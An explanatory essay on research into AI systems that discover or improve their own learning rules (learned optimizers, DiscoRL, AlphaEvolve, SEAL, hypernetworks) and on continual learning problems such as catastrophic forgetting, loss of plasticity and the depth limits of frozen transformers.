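Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by variation and selection. In the thesis, one level of programs solved problems, the next evolved better ways of evolving them, and each further level did the same for the level below. Computation then cost about 100 million times as much as it does now.

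In what Schmidhuber calls true recursive self-improvement, the first learning algorithm is written in a language that can express any program. The algorithm can modify its own code, including the code that makes the modifications, and a surrounding framework keeps only the useful changes. He excludes systems that only adjust settings such as mutation rates.

His success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, is a framework of this kind for a system that runs once, without restarts. Suppose the system earns 100 rewards in its first 100 minutes, makes change A, earns 130 in the next 100 minutes, makes change B, and then earns 110 in 100 minutes. Since A it has averaged 1.2 rewards a minute, above its lifetime average of 1.13, so the algorithm keeps A. Since B it has averaged only 1.1, so the algorithm undoes B. The average for A includes everything after it, because an early change may be useful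 mainly for the later changes it makes possible.

In 1992 Schmidhuber proposed a neural version, a recurrent network that can inspect and change its own weights, including those that control how it changes them. His 2003 Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He reports that the self-modifying programs of the 1990s worked well in challenging experiments. Yom writes that the vision of a network that rewrites its own learning algorithm "has not been realized in experiments". Both may be right, because they are describing different designs. Neither design produced the rules that engineers now use to train large networks.

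In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed a broader approach, an AI-generating algorithm that would search for network designs and learning algorithms and also generate the environments to train them in. Clune listed dozens of components that a hand-built general AI might need, and noted that the most ambitious attempts had combined about six to thirteen. With 50 components, each either included or left out, there would be about 10^15 combinations.

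Clune's main argument is historical. Researchers in computer vision spent decades writing detectors for edges and textures, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features replaced them. He expects the same to happen to the hand-designed parts of learning systems. His best example was automated search for network layouts, which had produced the most accurate image classifiers of the time. But gradient descent still trained those networks, so the trend had not yet reached the update rule. He also accepts that people might have to supply some of the basic components, such as the types of artificial neuron.

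### Learned optimizers

In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and co-authors replaced the formula for the weight change with a small LSTM network:

w ← w + g_φ(∇L(w), m)

Here g_φ is the LSTM, φ is its weights, and m is its memory of earlier gradients. The same LSTM updates each of the network's weights separately, so it can train a network of any size. The outer learner was ordinary gradient descent, which adjusted φ to lower the loss over training runs of about 100 steps.

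The learned optimizer trained a small digit classifier faster than the human-written rules it was compared with. These included Adam, a very common form of gradient descent that scales each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradients. The learned optimizer was still faster when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or an extra layer. It lost this advantage when the units used ReLU instead of the smoother activation function it had been trained with, a change Adam handles easily.

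One possible remedy was a much wider range of training problems. In 2022, Google researchers published VeLO, a learned optimizer trained on thousands of tasks. Its outer learner was an evolution strategy, which avoids exploding meta-gradients. The search took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 330 years on a single TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. VeLO was supposed to work on new problems without tuning.

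Fady Rezk and co-authors tested VeLO in 2023 on an independent set of benchmark problems. They found that it did not reliably reach better solutions than competing optimizers or reduce the training loss any faster. Users also had to choose one important setting for each problem, the planned length of the training run. On these problems, VeLO therefore saved no computation to offset what the search had used.

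### Evolving an algorithm from arithmetic

Learned optimizers receive a gradient as input, which limits how far they can depart from gradient descent. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, did not even assume a neural network. Each candidate was a short program with separate parts for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from each example. According to a *Science* report that appears to describe this work, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), the search began with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations and scored them on simple tasks, such as telling a cat from a truck. It then copied and altered the better programs, and went through thousands of candidates.

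The evolutionary search produced small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Later programs added refinements that people also use, such as rescaling the gradient to a standard length and averaging the weights over time. Quoc Le, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the solutions were simple compared with the most advanced algorithms and called the work a proof of principle.

This is some evidence for the human-written rule, since a search that could have produced almost any short program found the same rule. However, researchers had chosen operations that suit neural networks and tasks on which gradient descent was already known to work. If they had scored the candidates on parity, gradient descent would have failed, and the search would have needed to find something closer to elimination, which takes a longer program and gives the search few partial successes to build on.

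### Rules without a fixed formula

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and co-authors searched for the targets in reinforcement learning. Human-written algorithms usually have the agent (the system that acts) predict its future reward and use that prediction to judge its actions. Oh's group instead had the agent output a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. They used meta-gradients to train a second network, the Learned Policy Gradient, which produced targets for both the list and the agent's choice of actions.

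The search in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* ran 960 learners at a time in toy worlds, for about 10 billion steps in total. In one type of world, the agent saw 22 bits and had to find out which of them mattered. The search produced a rule with its own substitute for reward predictions and its own way of using later predictions to improve earlier ones. The rule then trained new agents on Atari video games, which are far more complex than anything in the search, and the paper describes their performance as "non-trivial". This transfer was remarkable, but as late as 2022, searches that began with this little built-in structure had not outperformed hand-written algorithms.

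Variable Shared Meta Learning, which Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber published in 2021, moved further from gradient descent. They replaced each weight of a network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs share one set of weights, which encodes the learning rule, but each has its own memory. A network with 1,000 connections, where each LSTM stores 16 numbers, can therefore hold 16,000 numbers about its task without making the learning rule any larger.

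The small LSTMs pass messages forward and backward through the network. With suitable shared weights, they can perform the usual gradient calculation just by running. A direct search for the shared weights found other procedures, which learned by quickly associating inputs with labels and also worked on datasets not used in the search. So a search can find a reusable learning rule that differs from gradient descent, although these experiments used small image datasets.

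### A rule discovered by playing games

The strongest result so far is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain, each agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. A meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced, and the agent moves towards them. In simplified form,

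w ← w − η∇_w[D(π̂, π_w) + D(ŷ, y_w)]

where π_w is the agent's action probabilities, y_w its other predictions, π̂ and ŷ the meta-network's targets for them, and D a measure of mismatch.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right. It goes left, receives a reward, and the meta-network outputs a target of 70 per cent for left. The agent computes its probabilities from a score for each action. With a standard measure of the mismatch between these probabilities and the target, the gradient for each score is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.2 for left and 0.2 for right. With a learning rate of 0.5, the left score rises by 0.1 and the right score falls by 0.1, so the chance of going left rises to 55 per cent.

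To improve the meta-network, the search needs a measure of how good that target was. If moving left always gives a reward of 1 and moving right gives 0, the agent's expected reward is now 0.55 per move. A target of 80 per cent would have raised it to 0.574, about 0.025 more. The search uses the meta-gradient to trace this effect back through the agent's update to the meta-network's weights, then adjusts them so that the target after a similar reward will be higher.

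The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares one meta-network, and the search combines their meta-gradients. New agents replace old ones after 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for agents both early and late in training.

Following derivatives through an agent's updates takes a great deal of memory, because the calculation needs the agent's state at every step. An agent with 100 million weights, trained with Adam, has about 1.2 gigabytes of weights and running averages. Twenty steps would take 24 gigabytes, before counting any activations. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, found a more efficient way to do the same calculation, which the DiscoRL team then used. It exploits the symmetry of the table of second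 derivatives to avoid storing many intermediate results. In a representative case, this cut the memory needed for these results by up to 95 per cent and the running time by 25 per cent. Kemaev and colleagues leave open whether the approach will work for networks with billions of weights.

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. The *Nature* paper reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Because the search used the same games, the score alone is weak evidence of transfer. But the meta-network never receives the screen, which makes it hard for the rule to store facts about a particular game, and every agent it trains has to learn the game from scratch.

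The team also used Disco57 to train agents on ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional worlds, neither of which the search had used. They then added both collections to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103, and tested it on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues describe the results as better than or competitive with the state of the art, depending on the benchmark. Performance improved as the search included more varied and complex environments. The agents' undefined predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's own choices would soon become.

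Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 14 years on one core. Disco57 reached its best form after roughly 34 billion steps of play.

This is an exception to the pattern Byrnes described. He replied to an earlier evolutionary search that people had done most of the design. That objection is weaker here, because meta-gradients set all the weights of a network that started at random. Still, people designed the agents, the environments and the measure of mismatch, and they kept a conventional estimate of each action's future reward among the agent's predictions. The search found a better rule for what an agent should learn from its experience, but people kept gradient descent, in the form of Adam, as the method for changing the agent's weights.

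### Tests outside DeepMind

Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have repeated the full search. Gaspard, an independent researcher, ran a small version with random neural networks in place of video games. Each of the 16 generated games lasts 128 steps. At each step, the player sees a state of 32 numbers, plus a clock, and chooses one of four actions. Half of the reward depends on matching a hidden strategy, and half on the state that follows. Gaspard used only games in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple patterns of play.

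The search used about 225 million steps of play, less than a hundredth of the number used to discover Disco57. The resulting rule trained better agents than its random starting version on all 26 games tested, including six made for people, so the discovery procedure has now worked for someone other than its developers. However, Gaspard ran the search only once and can't say how reliably it succeeds.

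The same experiment compared the released Disco103 with DQN, a human-written algorithm from 2015. The scores below are averages over five agents, each trained for 4 million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Random starting rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
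| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six games, and Disco103's lead on Seaquest is well within the variation between agents. Gaspard's conditions were very different from DeepMind's. The agents were small networks that read the games' memory or a few physical measurements instead of the screen, and they had far less time to learn. The comparison shows that the discovered rule isn't better than human-written ones in every setting, but it doesn't refute the *Nature* results.

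In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on agents whose partners were also learning, a situation its search had not included. In a short navigation task, a pair trained with Disco103 improved its score by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired one of the trained agents with the untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than two untrained agents. Most of the apparent progress therefore depended on the partner.

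When training ran eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents had settled into fixed habits and kept blocking partners who didn't share them. The discovered rule therefore had some success on a new kind of problem, although its updates don't account for how a partner will respond to them.

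### Language models that write algorithms

DiscoRL's rule is a network, so nobody can read it as a formula. A language model can instead propose a learning rule as ordinary code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models suggest changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score the new versions, and an evolutionary process builds on the best ones.

The company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of its Gemini language models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. That saves a lot of computing at Gemini's scale, but Gemini's learning rule did not change, because the faster operation returns the same numbers as the old one.

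AlphaEvolve has also produced something closer to a new rule. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* applies it to regret minimisation, a way of learning games such as poker where players can't see everything. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done, and it chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. With totals of 6 for raising and 2 for folding, it raises 75 per cent of the time. If the next round adds 4 to folding, the totals are equal and it raises half the time. If the rule halves the old totals before adding the 4, they become 3 and 5, and it raises only 37.5 per cent of the time.

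People had already invented this kind of discounting. AlphaEvolve found a version, VAD-CFR, that adjusts the discounting according to how volatile the learning has been, and it outperformed leading human-written versions. The formula is new and does not use a gradient, so it is a clearer example of a new update rule than the faster Gemini operation. But it modifies a method that people spent years developing, and it applies to a narrow class of games.

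Much of the other work by language models looks more like tuning. *DiscoGen* (2026) automatically generates tasks in which an AI system has to improve a learning algorithm. In one, a system works on two Atari games, Breakout and Freeway, while hidden games test whether its changes carry over. An automated process then rewrote the system's instructions based on the results. Its advice was to use 128 to 192 hidden units, adjust the learning rate and avoid extreme settings. The best run it cites raised the Breakout score from 70 to about 83 and left Freeway at 62. None of this advice changes the update rule, and any competent engineer might have given it.

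It is also unclear which kind of search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared approaches in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* because they found a "severe lack of comparison".

Faster code need not lead to faster research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude language models had achieved large speed-ups on training code in the company's own tests. In September 2026 it reported finding no sustained doubling of its research pace. The two findings are compatible. If running training code takes up a fifth of a project's time, making it ten times faster shortens the project by only 18 per cent, because the other four fifths take as long as before.

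Better learning rules would speed up the search for new ones only if they were used to train the systems that do the searching. DiscoRL and VAD-CFR both train game-playing systems, while the language models that propose new algorithms still learn by human-written versions of gradient descent. One enthusiast has converted Disco103 to PyTorch, a widely used programming library, hoping to train language models with it (*I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*). If training with Disco103 made a language model noticeably better at finding new learning rules, that would be much stronger evidence of self-improvement than higher scores on games.

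## Is it enough to keep gradient descent running while the system is in use?

Companies usually stop training a language model before they release it, so anything it learns from a user has to remain in its activations or in text it can read again later. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

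Some researchers think frozen weights aren't a major obstacle if the model has a long enough input and takes good notes. Others think a system can't master a new subject unless its weights change as it learns. If the second group is right, the simplest remedy is to keep running gradient descent while the system is in use, but continued training has its own problems.

### Imitating a million updates

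Steven Byrnes argued against relying on frozen weights in 2026. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, a person learning over a lifetime, and the deep Q network, which learns Atari games by trial and error. All three change their weights permanently, so later learning builds on earlier learning, and can discover things nobody showed them. Byrnes considers this much harder than keeping track of facts. He writes that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

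Byrnes then imagines a deep Q network that starts with random weights and learns the game Breakout over a million updates. A transformer trains on the whole record of that learning by predicting each next move, and engineers then freeze its weights. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over another 10 million moves to the point of playing in ways the deep Q network had never shown, even if its context could hold all those moves.

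An ideal imitator, such as Solomonoff induction, would succeed by identifying the deep Q network's own learning algorithm and running it. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method that considers every possible program and is far too slow for any real computer. A transformer is limited to the closest match among the computations it can perform, and its activations would have to reproduce what the deep Q network did by changing its weights a million times. Running the learning algorithm itself for millions of steps would not be imitation, but Byrnes concludes that it is the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after that many steps.

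He later extended the claim from imitation to all meta-learning. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few gradient steps in its activations, and perhaps what a person learns in a minute, but he doubts that it can imitate years of learning.

This argument is about what is practical, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because an inner learner need not copy its teacher's steps. In the coin-toss game, a policy with memory learns from one pull what a policy gradient with a small learning rate barely learns in ten. Byrnes has to assume that no similar shortcut exists for learning a whole field, which is plausible but unproven.

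### How many steps fit in one pass

The more specific version of the argument concerns serial depth, the number of steps a system can take when each depends on the one before. Information in a transformer moves only to later tokens and higher layers, so a result from layer 7 at the twelfth token can't reach layer 4 at the seventy-second. A longer prompt lets the transformer do more work in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps in one pass. If each layer performs one gradient step, a 60-layer transformer can perform 60, while the deep Q network performed a million.

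Byrnes's proposed test concerns the same limit. A language model trained without any linear algebra has to learn it from textbooks in its prompt. Understanding eigenvectors requires knowing matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what matrices are, so most sentences in the textbook would connect one unfamiliar idea to another.

Suppose the model needs six layers to build each new idea out of the ones below it. With 60 layers, it could build ten levels of ideas in one pass, but not an eleventh. A person can't absorb the whole book in one reading either, but after a few weeks the early chapters are familiar and the next reading starts from there. According to Byrnes, the frozen model starts again from the bottom on every pass.

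The six-layer figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Linear algebra might also need fewer than ten levels, in which case depth would not be what stopped the model.

### Passing results back to the early layers

A language model that writes as it works can spread a computation over many passes. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer of that pass can use what the last layer computed. If the model has 60 layers, writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 60,000 layers. The transformer that Xie, Chandra and colleagues studied works this way when it writes out successive estimates, so the number of updates depends on how much it writes, not on how many layers it has.

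In that experiment each estimate was a short list of numbers. Written text carries little information, at most about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. If a model wrote out a million weights after each of a million updates, at one token per weight, it would need a trillion tokens. To learn by writing, it would have to record what it had learned in far fewer tokens.

Byrnes has a different objection, which is that the model's notes are just more textbook material for the next pass. If the books already explain that a matrix represents a linear transformation, a note that repeats this won't help. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a model with no previous exposure to linear algebra.

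One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers. The commenter argued that the keys and values stored from such an explanation affect a later token in much the same way, in principle, as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that turned out to be useful and teach the model to try another when one failed. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it.

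Another participant pointed out that the entries stored at a given layer reflect only the processing done by the layers below it. The early layers of a new pass can therefore look up only shallow results. The most developed results are stored near the top, where only the top layers can use them.

The depth argument doesn't fully support Byrnes's claim that no text could help. Depth limits what one pass can build from nothing, but a pass may need to take only one small step. To multiply two matrices, a model needs the rule for multiplying them, not the whole theory, and it can write down the answer before going on. Byrnes accepts that a model could carry out any computation this way, but he doesn't count following a recipe as understanding. His test requires the model to extend the subject, and nobody has shown whether enough small steps would let it do that.

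A recurrent design could remove the depth limit. If the first layer received the last layer's output from the previous token, much more than one word would pass from each step to the next, and the chain of computation would grow with the length of the input. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could, in principle, use them as the billion weights of another learning algorithm. He doubts that training would ever produce such a network, or that it would run without an enormous loss of speed.

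An invented subject would test the depth argument more cleanly than linear algebra, because the experimenter could control how many levels of definitions it had. One frozen model would get the text and unlimited room for notes, while engineers trained a copy on the same text. If Byrnes is right, the frozen model should fail beyond some level however many notes it takes, and the trained copy should go further. If the frozen model does as well as the copy at every level, the depth argument is wrong, at least for subjects of that size. If both fail at the same level, ordinary gradient descent on the text doesn't solve the problem either.

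### How new training erases old skills

The trained copy in that experiment might also lose some of what it had learned before. Neural networks often do when they train on one thing after another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in the courier network, which has only two weights, one for distance and one for stops.

Suppose both weights start at 1, and the network trains on a trip of 1 kilometre with 1 stop that took 4 minutes. The two gradients are equal, so both weights rise to 2. It then trains on a trip of 1 kilometre with no stops that took 3 minutes. The stops weight doesn't move, because its input is zero, and the distance weight rises to 3. The network is now right about the second trip but predicts 5 minutes for the first.

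Weights of 3 and 1 would fit both trips, and alternating between the two during training would find them. The network could store both facts, but the loss in the second round of training didn't include the first trip. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) likewise blame forgetting on the learning algorithm, because networks that forget one task while learning another can usually learn both together.

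Irie and his co-authors compare several remedies on a standard test in which a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time and can't go back to earlier pictures. Plain stochastic gradient descent ended with 19.5 per cent accuracy over all ten digits, roughly what a network would score if it could recognise only the last two. Elastic weight consolidation, a human-written method that limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 19.8 per cent. Training on all the digits together gives nearly 100 per cent.

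Mixing old examples in with the new ones, known as replay, works much better, but it requires storing the old examples and doing extra training. Networks can also forget less than they appear to. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, cites several findings that earlier knowledge often survives in a network's inner layers, so retraining the output layers recovers much of it.

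### How a network stops being able to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired up ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and then classified 200 others. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well.

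On early tasks the networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The 2023 version of the work reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories of pictures, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones too, so forgetting was not an issue. At first the earlier training helped, but by the end the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same pictures.

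The worst failure came in reinforcement learning, when PPO was used to train a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction never changed, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. In reinforcement learning the data change whenever the learner's behaviour does, so even a fixed task requires continual learning.

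Many units in the networks had gone dormant. If training pushes a ReLU unit's bias so low that its weighted sum is negative for every input, its output and gradient are always zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Other units had become near copies of one another. A new network doesn't have these problems because its random starting weights give it a wide variety of units.

Dohare and colleagues therefore keep adding randomness. Their method, continual backpropagation, takes ordinary gradient steps and tracks how much each hidden unit contributes by multiplying the size of its output by the size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the network's output, and protects the unit from being replaced again until it has had time to become useful.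 In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments and to largely prevent it in the robot.

They conclude that methods based on gradient descent are "not enough" and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their own results are less clear-cut. L2 regularization, which is still plain gradient descent but on a loss with an added penalty for large weights, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But with the robot, the penalty kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't stick to good behaviour, and the best results came from combining the penalty with random replacement.

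Later work suggests that plasticity loss has more than one cause. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* distinguishes two contrasting types. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* links plasticity loss to fewer active units and shrinking gradients. It finds that it helps to use an activation function that gives each unit two outputs, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, so that a gradient can always reach the unit.

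All of these remedies are small, human-written changes to gradient descent. It is also unclear how much large language models need them. Dohare and colleagues found that smaller networks lost the most ability to learn, and wrote that a systematic study of language models would cost too much. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that companies already train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned before or left it unable to learn. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks overlap less, and prior training on a broad range of data also reduces forgetting.

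According to the same post, language models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each subject makes the next one easier. Someone who knows hundreds of mathematical concepts will pick up another one quickly. Language models have trained on vastly more material, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that training would suggest. Random units and smaller weights don't address this problem.

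### Letting the model choose its own training

Test-time training uses gradient descent on one problem at a time. Ekin Akyürek and co-authors applied it to ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Their program makes more examples by rotating, flipping and otherwise altering the grids, then briefly trains the language model on them before it answers. The change in the weights is temporary. This training, combined with worked examples in the prompt, outperformed the prompt alone. People wrote both the update rule and the procedure for making examples.

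*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) lets the model set part of that recipe. In the paper's system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains its own training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the model on the self-edit. To limit the computing resources this needs, SEAL uses LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin, trainable matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries, while the two thin matrices in a rank-8 addition have 64,000 in total.

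An outer loop of reinforcement learning trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for the same material, the program applies each to a separate copy, and a test shows which copies improved. The model then trains on the self-edits that worked. In one experiment, the material was a passage of text, and the model had to answer questions about it without seeing it. The model answered 33.5 per cent correctly after training on the passage itself and 47 per cent after training on SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits also worked better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

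On ARC puzzles, 72.5 per cent of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before the reinforcement learning. With no change to its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles. But the test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 29 of 40 self-edits succeeded. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve after test-time training with the best human-chosen settings, and SEAL did not do as well as those settings did.

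In SEAL the model writes each lesson, called a self-edit, but people wrote the rule that turns the lesson into new weights. SEAL therefore has that rule's usual weakness, losing accuracy on earlier passages as it applies more self-edits. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures the damage each edit would do, then accepts, scales down or rejects the edit. SEAL is also slow, since testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

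### Networks that write weights

A second network can produce the new weights directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the company Sakana AI, describes a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. It reads a document c and returns a LoRA addition to the language model's frozen weights θ:

θ_c = θ + H_φ(c)

Before release, gradient descent trains the hypernetwork's weights φ on many documents with questions and answers. The aim is for the altered model to answer as if the document were in its prompt. After this training, one pass through the hypernetwork replaces a whole training run. Gradient descent has thus found an update rule that nobody can read as a formula.

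*Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to a language model with 284 billion weights, 20 times larger than any earlier target. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the altered model predicts the next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time without the document in its prompt, about 22 percentage points better than the unaltered model. It receives the correct preceding text before each prediction, so the test measures recall of the wording, not ability to use the ideas. The paper presents the result as a basis for further work, not as a finished model.

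A commenter suggested Doc-to-LoRA to Byrnes as a counterexample, and he replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense. The depth argument gives one reason to agree. The hypernetwork reads the document in a single pass, so its number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on top of one another. To get past that limit, it would have to read the second chapter with the first already in its weights, then the third, and so on. The published tests don't show whether it could keep doing that without the additions interfering with one another.

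Irie and colleagues go a step further and let a network change its own weights while it runs. They use a weight matrix W that produces an output from each input, and also produces a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. In simplified form, the matrix then updates itself by

W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

Wk is what the matrix currently returns for the key, and Wq is the target. For a key of length 1, if Wk is 2, Wq is 4 and β is 0.5, the matrix will return 3 for that key next time. People wrote this formula, which is a form of the delta rule from 1960. Gradient descent chooses the starting values of W, which determine the keys, targets and learning rates that the matrix generates, but it takes no steps during use.

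The training loss includes remembering. The network learns task A and then task B from examples, and the loss adds up three errors:

−log p(A after A) − log p(B after A and B) − log p(A after A and B)

Each p is the probability the network gives to the right answer on a new example of that task. Without the third term, the network's learned procedure showed catastrophic forgetting: the network learned task B, but its accuracy on task A fell to about 20 per cent, which is chance with five categories. The error measured by the third term rose just as gradient descent was producing a procedure for learning each kind of task. Irie and colleagues suggest that a procedure that overwrites old knowledge is easier to find than one that preserves it. So gradient descent may produce an inner learner even when nobody set out to build one, but that learner won't necessarily keep what it learned earlier.

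With the third term, the network could still do task A. After further training on sequences of five tasks, it scored 84.3 per cent on the digit test, compared with 19.5 for plain gradient descent and 79 for the best competing method. It had trained on photographs and handwritten letters, not digits. The method did not work well on harder pictures. It averaged 68.3 per cent on a simplified set of photographs with two categories per task, while methods built on large pretrained networks score above 80 on the full version. Irie and colleagues also expect difficulty with many more categories, because each one makes the training sequences longer.

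### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues at Google observe that a transformer works at only two speeds. Its attention layers take in new information with every token, and its other weights never change after training. Brains seem to work at many speeds in between, so the researchers replace part of the transformer with a continuum memory system, whose blocks update at different intervals. One block might change every few tokens, another every few thousand and a third much more rarely. A fast block adapts quickly and soon overwrites what it learned, but a slower block may still hold some of it and can pass it back.

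Their model, Hope, combines this with a module that learns to modify itself, much like the matrix used by Irie and colleagues. People chose the speeds and the general form of the updates, and training determines the details. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in learning new languages and new categories of pictures, and in answering questions about new texts. They call their designs proofs of concept.

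They also propose that in all these systems, a network and the algorithm that trains it are the same kind of thing working at different speeds. An optimizer such as Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so it too is a small memory that learns from a stream of data. If they are right, outer and inner learners differ only in degree, but an engineer still has to find out which combination of speeds will work.

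Systems that control their own learning rate can become unstable. When the courier network overshot because its learning rate was too high, a person could lower the rate. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part of Hope to images, found that unconstrained self-modification was unstable in that setting and added a human-designed limit on the size of each step.

### Notes in place of new weights

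Commercial systems have mostly avoided these problems by keeping their weights fixed. Programming assistants read files of instructions and lessons from earlier sessions, and chat services keep short notes about their users. Other systems search a store of past documents and copy the relevant ones into the prompt. Companies could train on every conversation, but it is often unclear what the right lesson from a conversation is, and careless updates damage existing skills. Keeping different weights for each user would also be expensive.

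*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that these methods might be enough if combined. A model would write notes, look them up when needed, and occasionally train on them to move the knowledge into its weights. The obstacles might then be mainly cost and engineering, which should ease as smaller models become more capable. The post also considers the opposite possibility, that systems need to lose the sharp boundary between prompt and weights.

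One of Byrnes's critics added that most valuable work may need little learning of the deep kind. Automating AI research, for example, would draw on statistics, computing and machine learning, which language models already know. A model that had to learn only the details of a project could keep them in its notes.

Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by imagining Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who has a database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks and is asked to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can't use an entry on laser safety because he doesn't know what a laser is, and he can't understand the entries that explain it. He would need years of study before the database became helpful. Language models are in a much better position because training has already given them most of the concepts people have written down. On this account, notes work well for a company's code or a user's preferences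 but would fail for a science that doesn't exist yet.

The success of current products is therefore weak evidence against Byrnes. When a commenter mentioned programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, Byrnes replied that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. That may be true, but, as Vaniver noted about task location, people can relabel any success this way. Testing a system on a subject that is definitely missing from its training data would avoid this problem.

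Companies do update the weights of models in their products, though in larger steps. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has trained its Composer model on data from real use and released updates as often as every five hours. More commonly, a company trains its next model partly on what it learned from people's use of the last one. Gradient descent then keeps running across a series of models, while people decide what each model should learn from the use of earlier ones.
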